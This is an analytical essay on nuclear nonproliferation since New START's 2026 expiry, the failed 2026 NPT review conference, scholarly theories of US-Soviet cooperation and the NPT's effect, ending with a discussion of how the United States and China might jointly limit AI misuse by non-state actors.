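New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Putin had suspended Russia's participation in 2023, which ended hopes of resuming inspections, but said he would respect the limits. He later offered to keep to them for another year. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, writes in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump turned the offer down and let the treaty lapse without trying to negotiate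 a successor. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, wanted a new kind of arms control that included China. China's arsenal is much smaller, at an estimated 600 warheads, but Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* puts its growth at about 100 a year.

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, a day after the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaching its safeguards obligations. Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is most of the way to weapon grade. Nine days after Israel's attack, American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. According to Croucher (2026) in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, that war had settled into rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz by November.

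Russia and China opposed almost everything that the Western powers did about Iran's programme. Both voted against the IAEA finding. When Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions in September 2025, Russia and China called the move legally void, although they had agreed to the procedure for it in 2015. In May 2026 Xi Jinping and Putin accused the United States and Israel of breaking international law by attacking Iran, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026).

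Neither Russia nor China has publicly supported an Iranian bomb, and in June 2025 Russia offered to remove Iran's enriched uranium, as it had done before. Both could also point out that Iran had been complying with the nuclear agreement until the United States left it. But neither had an effective way of its own to put pressure on Iran, and Russia's offer to store the uranium was useful only if someone persuaded Iran to give it up.

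### Four weeks in New York

The next review conference opened on 27 April 2026, two months into the war. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the draft final document shrank from 13 pages to eight. By the end, most of the argument concerned one sentence: "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Diplomats told them that the American delegation insisted on criticising Iran by name. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected nuclear plants.

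On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not put the document forward. The Americans then proposed adopting only the paragraphs on improving future reviews. Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well. China's delegate argued that the draft was a package and that the conference could not adopt only part of it, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

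The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to fail. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each deadlocked over a single regional issue. In 2015 the United States blocked the text over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, an idea from a resolution it had sponsored in 1995 to get the treaty extended. Washington and Moscow have each blocked agreement at a review conference when the text concerned an ally or a war of their own.

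Flatoff and Kimball report that the final draft also dropped the paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme, apparently because Russia objected, and that the omission upset Japan and South Korea. Forty years earlier, Soviet officials had taken credit in Washington for bringing North Korea into the treaty.

The five nuclear states did cooperate on one subject. According to Flatoff and Kimball, they worked together to remove passages from the draft that would have committed them to specific steps on disarmament. The United Nations account lists references to no first use of nuclear weapons, a successor to New START and a halt in producing fissile material among the language dropped from the draft. Scholars use the term "collusion" for rivals acting together to restrain everyone else. Joint resistance to disarmament commitments was the part of the old collusion that non-nuclear states liked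 least, and it had survived better than the part that protected them.

Chatham House contrasts this with the 1985 review conference, where the American and Soviet delegations put their disputes aside and helped reach a consensus. They did so even though their countries' arsenals were near their peak and Israel had bombed an inspected reactor in Iraq four years before. The comparison is a little unfair to the diplomats of 2026, because the United States would have had to accept criticism of its own bombing, whereas in 1981 it had joined the rest of the Security Council in condemning Israel's.

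### Allies think about their own bombs

The wars also revived the question of whether American allies needed their own nuclear weapons. The superpowers had largely settled it in the 1960s, when American guarantees persuaded allies such as West Germany to do without them. In January 2023 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said that his country might build its own if the threat from North Korea grew. In polls, usually about seven in ten South Koreans are in favour. The United States responded in April by setting up a joint group to discuss nuclear plans, much like the one Robert McNamara had offered the West Germans in 1965, and Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT.

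In Europe, doubts about American protection centred on Trump. In March 2025 Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, told parliament that Poland should look at options connected with nuclear weapons. The same week President Emmanuel Macron offered to discuss extending French nuclear protection to France's allies, and Friedrich Merz, now the German chancellor, has taken up the idea. France has since announced that it will expand its nuclear programme. French protection might substitute for national arsenals, as American protection has, or it might get more governments used to the idea that they cannot rely on Washington. No American ally is known to have started a weapons programme.

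Moscow still wants Germany and Poland not to have nuclear weapons. Washington's position is less certain than it was. As a candidate in 2016, Trump suggested that Japan and South Korea might be better off with their own nuclear weapons.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin met for 80 minutes on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, China, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. The leaders of the three countries had never met as a group before. Trump and Xi also talked about AI at the summit. The three leaders issued a four-point "declaration toward peace". The first three points concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

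The nuclear clause, in the fourth point of the official text, contains only two statements (Global Times, *Full text*, 2026). The three leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and they promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". Ozimek (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* that the three governments' published versions differ mainly in the order of the names.

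The clause has no timetable, agenda or list of negotiators. It also doesn't mention the NPT, Iran or North Korea, although Trump said at the summit that "we're not going to let Iran have a nuclear weapon", according to The American Conservative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin End Summit With 'Joint Declaration of Peace'*. The five-power statement of January 2022 at least mentioned the NPT and its disarmament clause.

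Kimball calls the result "useful but woefully insufficient". He points out that the three countries already have a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France, which has produced no tangible results on arms control since it began in 2010. Croucher suggests putting the declaration in the trash. He also notes that Reagan and Gorbachev at least mentioned Afghanistan in their 1987 summit statement, while the Shenzhen text names no current war. Merz objected that a "Yalta format" would not bring peace. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

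The better argument for the declaration concerns China. Beijing has long refused arms control talks with Washington and Moscow until they make deep cuts in their own arsenals. It held one round of talks with the Americans in November 2023, then broke them off over arms sales to Taiwan. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published statement at Shenzhen left out the usual demand for cuts. The omission may mean less than it seems to, because Trump told Fox News the same morning that the Chinese had answered his requests by asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons.

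The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) said it would be a significant outcome if the leaders committed to expert talks and gave clear directives to start them. The leaders made that commitment, but no directive is public. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, did promise working-level coordination.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests where experts could begin. The United States and Russia still carry out several Cold War measures to reduce nuclear risks, and their risk reduction centres still operate day and night. On 11 September 2001, the United States used its centre to assure Moscow that its military alert was not aimed at Russia. China could set up a centre of its own, and the three countries could agree to notify one another of missile launches in advance, as Russia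 already does with each of the other two. These proposals are sensible and would reduce the danger of war among the three, but they would not help stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

### Does the common interest survive?

Cooperation between 2014 and 2018 supports the view that a common interest in stopping proliferation can survive hostility. While Russia and the United States were imposing sanctions on each other and backing opposite sides in Ukraine and Syria, they still limited Iran's nuclear programme together and removed uranium from other countries. All three powers remain in the treaty, and none of them openly wants Iran to have a bomb.

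It is hard to name a case since 2022 in which Washington acted together with Moscow or Beijing to restrain a third country's nuclear program. The evidence from this period better fits the view that the common interest now produces only statements. In 1977 Brezhnev told Carter which country was preparing a nuclear test and asked him to stop it, whereas the three leaders at Shenzhen promised to talk about proliferation without naming any country.

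One explanation for the breakdown is that there are now too many powers. *Durable institution under fire*, published before the invasion of Ukraine, argues that two superpowers, and later the United States alone, could lead the effort against proliferation, but that cooperation gets harder as more countries matter and as challengers see less reason to uphold rules the United States prefers. This probably explains part of the trouble, but the article dates the change to the decade from the late 2000s, and seven countries negotiated the Iran agreement in the middle of that decade.

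The wars explain more. Russia seems to have valued North Korean shells above the sanctions it had voted for, and the United States chose first sanctions and then bombing over an agreement that Iran was keeping. China has mostly sided with Russia and has lost little by doing so. All three may still dislike proliferation about as much as they did in 2015, but each now wants something else more. If that is right, the Shenzhen dialogue has the best chance with a country that none of the three currently needs, unlike Iran or North Korea.

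## Why the superpowers cooperated, and whether it slowed the spread

If a shared dislike of proliferation is not enough to make rivals cooperate, something else must also have led the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate in the 1960s. As the archives have opened, historians and political scientists have argued about what it was. They disagree even more about whether the cooperation kept the number of nuclear states down.

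Two explanations of the NPT were already common. One is that the treaty is a grand bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. The other is that it is a cartel, which the two superpowers imposed on everyone else. The bargain explanation leaves out who deals with a government that takes the reactors and builds a bomb anyway, and the cartel explanation is incomplete because two superpowers could hardly police more than a hundred countries by themselves.

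### Two enforcers and many volunteers

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman combined the two explanations in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They used a game-theoretic model, which works out mathematically what each player will do when its best choice depends on what the others do. In their model, every state other than the two superpowers decides whether to seek nuclear weapons, and the superpowers decide whether stopping those that do is worth the effort.

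*Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), a collection of reviews of the article, explains that most states in this theory would rather live without nuclear weapons than in a world full of nuclear states. They will abstain if they expect their neighbours to abstain. A few others, the spoilers, want the bomb whatever anyone else does, and in the model only the superpowers can stop them. The superpowers have to act together, partly to share the burden and partly because each fears that if it threatens a third country alone, the other will offer that country protection and gain a client.

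The main prediction is that the superpowers can sustain coercion only if most states comply willingly. Willing compliance also depends on coercion, because the willing states would reconsider if they saw other states refuse and go unpunished. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the two governments reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and left particular states worse off.

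An example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Suppose that each rival loses 10 units whenever another state gets nuclear weapons, through lost influence and added danger, and that stopping that state means losing 16, in money and damaged relations. Neither rival will act alone, because it would lose 16 to avoid losing 10. If they split the burden equally, each loses 8 to avoid losing 10, so both will act. Neither can leave the work to the other, because the other would then stop too.

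Now suppose that each rival has 24 to spend. Their combined 48 is enough to stop three states. They could not stop a fourth that was determined to build a bomb, so preventing further spread would depend on all the remaining states choosing to comply. Persuading two more states to sign, perhaps by adding a clause on reactors or disarmament, would save the rivals 32, or two-thirds of their combined budget.

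The deal breaks down if a rival gains enough from letting its own ally arm. Suppose that each rival has one ally that wants a bomb, and that the bomb would be worth 3 to the ally's patron because it would tie down some of the other side's forces. A patron that lets its ally arm then loses 7 (10 minus 3), which is less than the 8 it would lose by helping to stop the ally. The other rival would lose the full 16 by stopping that ally alone, so it does nothing.

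| Outcome (invented numbers) | Cost to rival A | Cost to rival B |
|---|---|---|
| The rivals stop both allies | 16 | 16 |
| A's ally arms and the rivals stop B's | 15 | 18 |
| B's ally arms and the rivals stop A's | 18 | 15 |
| Both allies arm | 17 | 17 |

Each rival loses 1 less by letting its own ally arm than by stopping it, whatever the other rival does. But if both let their allies arm, each loses 17, whereas each would lose only 16 if both stopped them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The rivals could escape it with an agreement that each trusted the other to keep. They would also have less reason to let their allies arm if the allies' bombs were worth less to them. If an ally's bomb were worth only 1 to its patron, for example, the patron would lose 9 by letting the ally arm and 8 by stopping it.

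### Why the change came in the 1960s

Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers became less tempted to let their clients acquire nuclear weapons. They argue that the two could have pushed for a non-proliferation treaty in the 1950s, but that until well into the 1960s each saw "substantial advantages" in letting selected clients have the bomb. Then both had to deal with allies that had acquired nuclear weapons and become harder to manage. France left NATO's military command in 1966, and China broke with Moscow altogether.

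Leopoldo Nuti, an Italian historian who reviewed the article for Maddux and Macdonald's forum, disagrees that France and China were the main cause, though he thinks they had some influence. In his view, Soviet leaders had worried about Germany all along, and the more fundamental change was that the superpowers were becoming vulnerable to each other's missiles. When the United States was fairly safe from attack, it could share nuclear weapons with its allies to strengthen NATO. Once Soviet missiles could destroy American cities, it needed firm control over every weapon that might start a war. Nuti therefore sees non-proliferation as partly a result of the superpowers' wish to stabilise Europe.

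His account of Soviet policy relies on research by the historian Balazs Szalontai, who quotes a Soviet diplomat at the UN saying "the treaty is directed against the FRG", meaning West Germany. The diplomat added that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. India's criticism of the treaty in 1967 and 1968 annoyed Moscow mainly because it might encourage the West Germans to resist the treaty. West Germany had signed by the time India exploded its nuclear device in 1974.

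A third explanation is fear that one country's bomb would lead its neighbours to build their own. Miller (2015) finds in American archives that officials were more willing to share nuclear weapons, or to let selected countries have them, when they thought this unlikely. As the fear grew, they came to want a treaty covering every country.

The two governments probably had different reasons for cooperating. Nuti seems right about Moscow, where the foreign ministry ranked West Germany first among the countries it feared in 1966. The Soviet Union had also stopped helping China's bomb programme in 1959, several years before it agreed to a treaty. Miller's explanation fits Washington better, since the Gilpatric Committee began its work weeks after China's first test and worried about India and Japan. Nuti's argument requires only mutual vulnerability, so it isn't contradicted by the fact that the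 United States still had about three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1968. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had made both governments acutely aware of that vulnerability.

### How well the model fits

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory against data on how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join the NPT or broke its rules, and they report that the data support the theory's predictions. They also document the two governments responding together to suspicious nuclear activity and pressing reluctant states to join the treaty. In their account, neither superpower offered help or reassurance to countries trying to get the bomb.

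Coe and Vaynman classify Italy as an early supporter of the treaty that needed only some diplomatic attention, but Nuti's research shows that Italy fought the treaty hard and ratified it only in 1975. If countries counted as willing supporters were really resisting, the superpowers had to work harder than the classification suggests. Nuti also points out that smaller powers can stop a nuclear programme, as Israel did when it bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

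His third objection concerns Romania. Coe and Vaynman argue that neither superpower interfered with the nuclear status of countries in the other's bloc. But the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe has shown that the United States used the prospect of nuclear exports to encourage Romania's independence from Moscow. The technology was civilian, so this was very different from arming an ally, but the United States was still using nuclear technology to gain an advantage over its partner in the treaty.

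Coercion worked best with South Korea and Taiwan, which could not realistically have turned to the Soviet Union for protection, so Washington needed little Soviet restraint to make them give up their weapons programmes. Soviet restraint mattered more with countries that could buy from either side, such as Libya, which reportedly had to ratify the NPT before Moscow would supply a research reactor. The model is therefore a good explanation of why the treaty needed both superpowers, but a weaker one of how each later treated its own allies.

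### American strategy and competing sellers

Some scholars give the Soviet Union a smaller part. Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, argues that the United States has gone to extraordinary lengths since 1945 to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons. He ranks this aim with containing communism and promoting an open world economy, the two aims usually attributed to American foreign policy. Washington's methods included treaties, coercion and promises of protection, used on friends as well as enemies. On this view, cooperation with Moscow was another method, and Washington adopted it because it served American interests.

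Gavin's account explains why American governments restrained allies whose bombs might have helped against the Soviet Union, but it covers so many policies that it is hard to test. Julia Macdonald notes that these include civilian nuclear cooperation, American weapons on allied soil and even the Multilateral Force, and she wonders what would fall outside it. Another reviewer, Elisabeth Roehrlich, observes that Johnson's officials left out Atoms for Peace when they claimed that every American government since the war had opposed the spread of nuclear weapons.

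Washington's exceptions for Israel and Pakistan are also hard to reconcile with the view that nonproliferation mattered as much to it as containment. Nuti concludes that Washington put containment first when the two aims conflicted, and that Soviet leaders made a similar choice over India.

Gheorghe explains the pattern by competition among suppliers. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), she divides the participants into buyers, suppliers and "thwarters", the great powers that try to limit what suppliers sell. Suppliers compete for market share, so a buyer can play them off against each other to get sensitive technology with fewer conditions. The great powers can prevent this by organising the suppliers into a cartel, as they tried in London in 1975. She expects this to work most often when there is only one great power and least often when there are several. With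 two, she expects the result to depend largely on how intense their rivalry is.

She counts ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons. Seven did so between 1945 and 1974, and two between 1975 and 1990. From 1991 to 2014, one state acquired them and one gave them up. These counts are weaker support than they seem, because the first seven include the United States and the Soviet Union, which nobody could have stopped. Without those two, five states acquired weapons in the thirty years of the early Cold War, or one every six years, and two did in the sixteen years of the late Cold War, or one every eight. The rate fell only slightly between those periods, and the clear drop came only after 1990.

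The theory also fits poorly with the timing of cooperation. The superpowers finished the NPT during the Vietnam War and held regular consultations on proliferation through the hostile early 1980s. Gheorghe predicted that after 2014 several competing great powers would struggle to cooperate and more states would get the bomb. The first prediction has come true. No new nuclear state has appeared, but twelve years is too short to refute the second when the earlier gaps were six or eight.

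Bell (2023) is similarly pessimistic about the United States alone, arguing that the factors behind its past success are all declining and that it will have to "pay more" for nonproliferation agreements.

### The volunteers

Two determined superpowers could not have produced a treaty that most of the world was willing to sign, and neither could a cartel of suppliers. The historians Roland Popp and Andreas Wenger edited a collection of articles on the treaty's origins that documented the superpowers' mutual interest in it (reviewed in H-Diplo/ISSF, 2015). Popp's later chapter, *The Long Road to the NPT* (2017), describes how superpower collusion gave way to global compromise. A book by Lottaz and Iwama includes Hunt's chapter on neutral and non-aligned countries, as well as studies of Ireland, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland.

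This work explains why so many states complied by choice, which is the half of Coe and Vaynman's theory that they treat most briefly. It also suggests that these states' willingness to comply was not fixed in advance. The superpowers gave up fairly little in their concessions to Mexico, Sweden and others, and they did not have to threaten the states that the concessions won over.

### When to keep quiet about a violation

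If governments comply voluntarily because they expect others to comply, news of a violation can do harm. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that exposing a violator can show other governments that cheating is more common than they thought and that nobody can punish it. A frightened neighbour may then start its own nuclear programme. Their argument complicates the common assumption that exposure helps to enforce a rule.

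In one formal model of monitoring, a state such as the United States can find a violation and hide it, whereas an agency such as the IAEA has to report what it finds. The state has most reason to stay silent when the violation would alarm others and the state can do little about it. American silence about Israel's weapons fits this reasoning well, but Washington may simply not have wanted to embarrass a friend.

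Some statistical evidence supports the underlying worry. Kaplow (2014) studied violations of the nonproliferation rules and found strong evidence that the regime's track record affects whether other states comply. Because that record can encourage compliance as well as discourage it, his finding also supports catching violators and dealing with them openly.

*Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Pauly, 2021) offers another reason for discretion. Most nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses, so a government caught working on weapons can claim that its purpose was peaceful. Pauly argues that such a government is more likely to back down, because it can avoid the political damage of admitting that it gave in. South Africa's denials in 1977 illustrate both the method and its weakness, since the weapons programme continued.

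*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* makes the opposite argument. The Security Council can act only on violations that somebody has detected, and other governments are more likely to support action if the findings come from impartial experts. The two positions can be partly reconciled. Secrecy works when one or two powers can apply enough pressure by themselves, as the United States could with South Korea, but when many governments have to join in sanctions, they need to see the evidence. Secrecy also prevents other states from telling whether the powers are quietly solving a problem or ignoring it.

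### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Kennedy feared there would be fifteen or twenty by 1975, but there were seven that year, counting Israel and India. By one widely used count, more than thirty states have explored building nuclear weapons, so there were plenty of candidates. But forecasts like Kennedy's cannot show what would have happened without the treaty, because they were guesses by people who wanted to frighten governments into action.

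The treaty's defenders can point to a good record. Only North Korea has left it, and no member has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under its safeguards, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The second claim is true but gives a slightly too favourable picture of the treaty. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member until the 1991 war exposed it, and North Korea made its first plutonium as a member.

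The main objection is that the states that joined the treaty were mostly those that did not want a bomb. Of the eight countries on Robert McNamara's list of potential nuclear states, China, India, Israel and South Africa built nuclear weapons, and none of them was a member at the time. The other four, West Germany, Japan, Australia and Sweden, all joined and none built a bomb. This perfect correlation would also appear if the treaty had no effect and governments had signed or refused according to what they already intended.

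Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how willing each state was to bind itself, apart from its decision on the NPT, using the pattern of treaties that states had joined, much as political scientists estimate a legislator's views from votes on many bills. When they compared states with similar preferences, NPT members were still less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons. They suggest that inspections and exchanges of information make cheating riskier, and that a ratified treaty gives domestic opponents of a bomb something to appeal to.

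The design can reduce the selection problem but not remove it, because a country can be generally willing to sign treaties and still be interested in nuclear weapons. Two countries might be equally willing to sign treaties on trade and the sea while only one has a nuclear-armed enemy. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, the second part of the essay, reports that thirteen quantitative studies reached varied results, and discusses whether statistics can settle the question at all.

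There are good reasons for doubt. Very few states have built a bomb, so reclassifying two or three can change a study's result. Many countries joined the treaty within a few years of each other, while exporters were tightening their rules and the superpowers were applying more pressure, so the treaty's effect is hard to separate from these other changes. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow adds that most studies assume the causes of proliferation were the same in 2010 as in 1945, although the technology has become easier to obtain and the treaty did not exist for the first twenty-five years.

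The best reply to the selection objection is that some states with an interest in nuclear weapons did join the treaty. Italy, West Germany, Japan and Australia all had politicians or officials who wanted to keep the option of building them, and these countries signed under pressure after long arguments. South Korea and Taiwan worked towards a bomb while they were members. In these cases membership gave Washington a promise to enforce, but its leverage came mostly from American protection and the threat of withdrawing it.

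Another of Nicholas Miller's studies, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), explains why such pressure can look weaker than it is. After Congress made sanctions a credible threat in the late 1970s, governments that depended on the United States tended not to start weapons programmes. The programmes that did start belonged mostly to isolated governments, on which sanctions usually failed. Counting only the sanctions that Washington imposed therefore leaves out the countries that the threat deterred.

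A more sceptical article on Bunk, a history website, calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier". The treaty lacked effective verification and did not include two of the five recognised nuclear powers or several countries with weapons programmes. That judgement is fair for 1970 but less so for 1990, by which time suppliers had agreed on common rules and Washington had stopped two allies from building bombs.

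Four states have built their first nuclear weapon or device since the treaty opened for signature: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. The evidence suggests that the treaty and the pressure behind it prevented several more, with South Korea and Taiwan the strongest cases and West Germany a plausible one. It does not show that the treaty accounts for the whole difference between today's nine nuclear-armed states and the twenty once predicted. It is harder to say how much of the effect came from US–Soviet cooperation. There would have been no worldwide treaty without Moscow, but American pressure on allies could have worked without Soviet help.

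### Did cooperation make the rivals less hostile?

If the spiral model is right, the joint work should have reassured each side about the other and reduced their hostility more generally. In *Progress Unseen* (2006), the historian Hal Brands similarly argues that Johnson's arms control policy helped prepare the détente of the 1970s, which people usually credit to Nixon. The NPT showed that the two governments could negotiate a major agreement despite Vietnam, and it led directly to the announcement of talks on strategic missiles.

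The best evidence for Brands's argument concerns Germany. The treaty reduced Moscow's fear of a West German bomb in a way Soviet officials could check, because international inspectors would visit West German plants. In August 1970 West Germany and the Soviet Union signed a treaty renouncing force and accepting Europe's existing borders, and in 1971 the four occupying powers reached an agreement on Berlin, the site of the most dangerous crises of the previous decade. Brandt's wish for better relations with the East drove much of this, but Moscow would have found it far harder to respond if West Germany had still been asking for a share in a nuclear fleet.

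Nuti reverses cause and effect. In his account, the Cuban crisis frightened both governments into seeking a more stable relationship, which led first to the test ban, then to the NPT and then to détente. The order of events supports him, since the two sides set up a hotline and agreed on the test ban in 1963, three years before they settled Articles I and II of the NPT. Brands may still be right about the treaty's later effect, since an agreement that results from better relations can improve them further.

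Beyond the German question, it is hard to find evidence that cooperation on proliferation reassured the two rivals. The Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia within weeks of signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its arsenal kept growing until 1986. In October 1973 the United States raised the alert level of its nuclear forces to warn Moscow against intervening in the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Later in the decade the rivals backed opposite sides in Angola while their diplomats worked together in the London suppliers' group. If cooperation had generally reassured them, they should have become less hostile as it deepened, but their consultations became regular in the 1980s, when relations were close to their worst.

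The deterrence model does no better. It implies that Moscow should have taken the American retreat from the Multilateral Force as weakness and demanded more. Instead, the Soviet Union made concessions of its own on nuclear sharing. This is only a weak test, since the planned fleet was already close to being abandoned.

The record fits the idea of a common danger better than it fits either model, because the two governments worked together to keep third countries from getting nuclear weapons without visibly changing their view of each other's intentions.

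## Which dangerous AI capabilities could two rivals keep from others?

American and Chinese companies develop most of the world's leading AI systems, and people in both countries fear what criminals, terrorists or hostile governments could do with them. A similar shared fear led Washington and Moscow to cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons. But fissile material is hard to make, while a finished AI model is a computer file that is easy to copy.

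Developers train a model on huge amounts of text and other data, usually with thousands of specialised chips. Training produces a set of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model on far fewer chips, sometimes only a handful. A company can sell access to a closed model while keeping the weights on its own computers, or it can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Diffusion is the spread of an AI capability beyond those who first had it.

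### A nonproliferation plan and its critics

The best-known attempt to apply the nuclear precedent is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Most of the debate about it concerned its proposal that the great powers deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. The paper proposes nonproliferation for a separate problem, keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips to restrict their spread, companies would guard the weights of dangerous models, and developers would add safeguards to stop models from helping with attacks.

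In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that AI may soon make it much easier to hack a power grid or release a new pathogen, and that some people would try. But she thinks a serious attempt to deny them the technology indefinitely would fail and would damage freedom.

Toner argues that training the best model costs more every year, so few companies can do it and governments can watch them. But the cost of matching an ability that another model already has falls very quickly. A government worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, would therefore have to police smaller and smaller computers. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil made anyone with a large plot of land a suspect.

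Estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, support her claim about cost. OpenAI used about 21 septillion calculations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 septillion, less than a fifth as many, for the May 2025 version of its R1 model. R1 scored 142 on Epoch's index of general capability, compared with 126 for GPT-4. The estimates leave out any benefit that DeepSeek got from the outputs of other models.

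In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object to the analogy for different reasons. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere, and they think AI has no such input. They also argue that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually, so there is no obvious threshold to keep countries from crossing. They would rather govern AI through standards bodies and existing regulators, such as those for aviation and medicines.

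The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Toner favours keeping new capabilities private for a while, and Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can make competitors take longer to catch up. Toner also finds that when she presses advocates of nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two. So the practical disagreement is mostly about how long a delay is achievable and how much intrusion it would justify. Nuclear controls aim for permanent denial, and the critics are right that this is unrealistic for a capability that keeps getting cheaper.

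### Proposals for Washington and Beijing

Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* discusses what the United States and China could do together, which Toner and the AI Frontiers essay say little about. Its essays are by participants in an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

Kyle Chan, an American participant, makes three proposals. The two governments could agree on safety guidelines for models, including limits on help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Otherwise attackers would choose the less restrictive country's models, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". The governments could also tell each other about people who have tried to misuse models, perhaps with examples of what those people asked for. And they could set up an emergency channel, so that a group could not start a crisis between them by disguising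 its attack as Chinese or American.

All three have Cold War counterparts. In the 1970s, the London suppliers agreed on common export conditions for the same reason that Chan wants common guidelines. Brezhnev warned Carter about a South African nuclear test site in the Kalahari, and the risk reduction centres still connect Washington and Moscow. Chan's version of the warning may be harder to give, because a company that shares a hacker's requests may reveal how its own monitoring works.

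The Chinese respondents agree that the danger is real. Zheng Lefeng explains that the nuclear regime also constrained terrorists, through controls on materials, governments' responsibility for what happened on their territory, and a consensus among the major powers that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. He doubts that the same approach can work for a cheap commercial technology that is already widespread. He wants the two governments to agree on red lines for the most dangerous uses and then take them to the United Nations, because under an agreement between only two countries, attackers could still use models from a third. Qi Haotian prefers small practical steps, such as parallel safeguards on models' answers to chemical and biological questions, and insists that cooperation must not hold back development elsewhere.

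Other Chinese writers make similar arguments. Sun, in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, wants the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" and lists biological risks and terrorist use of AI among the risks they share. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has published papers proposing cooperation on cyber and biological risks (CISS) and the inclusion of misuse by non-state actors in the official dialogue (CISS). An expert whom China Daily (2026) interviewed made the comparison with Washington and Moscow directly, calling cooperation "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession. On the American side, Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* also calls the US–Soviet experience instructive, though not completely analogous.

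Chinese authors have a practical reason to like this subject. Zheng says openly that the aim should be to restrict what non-state actors can get, not to constrain either country's own AI. He and Qi warn against broad denial of technology, which is presumably also a comment on American chip controls. Still, it helps that both sides can discuss this danger in public, whereas Khrushchev refused even to talk about the Chinese bomb.

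TechCentral's *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the US and Chinese governments said they planned to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises limiting such talks to a modest exchange of technical practices, with no negotiated commitments, and leaving out export controls, policy on open models and Chinese access to American models. This would probably make the talks easier to sustain, but they would not cover open models, which are the easiest way for a criminal to get a capable model. Michael O'Hanlon, another American in the Brookings collection, supports Chan's ideas but points out that laboratories and computers lack the large physical footprint that helps inspectors, and that nobody has managed to design a verification system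 for the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Cyberattack and biological weapons

Chan lists many kinds of misuse, including fake videos, phishing and autonomous drones. Most proposals focus on cyberattacks and biological weapons because a small group could do enormous damage with either. The evidence that AI already helps is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

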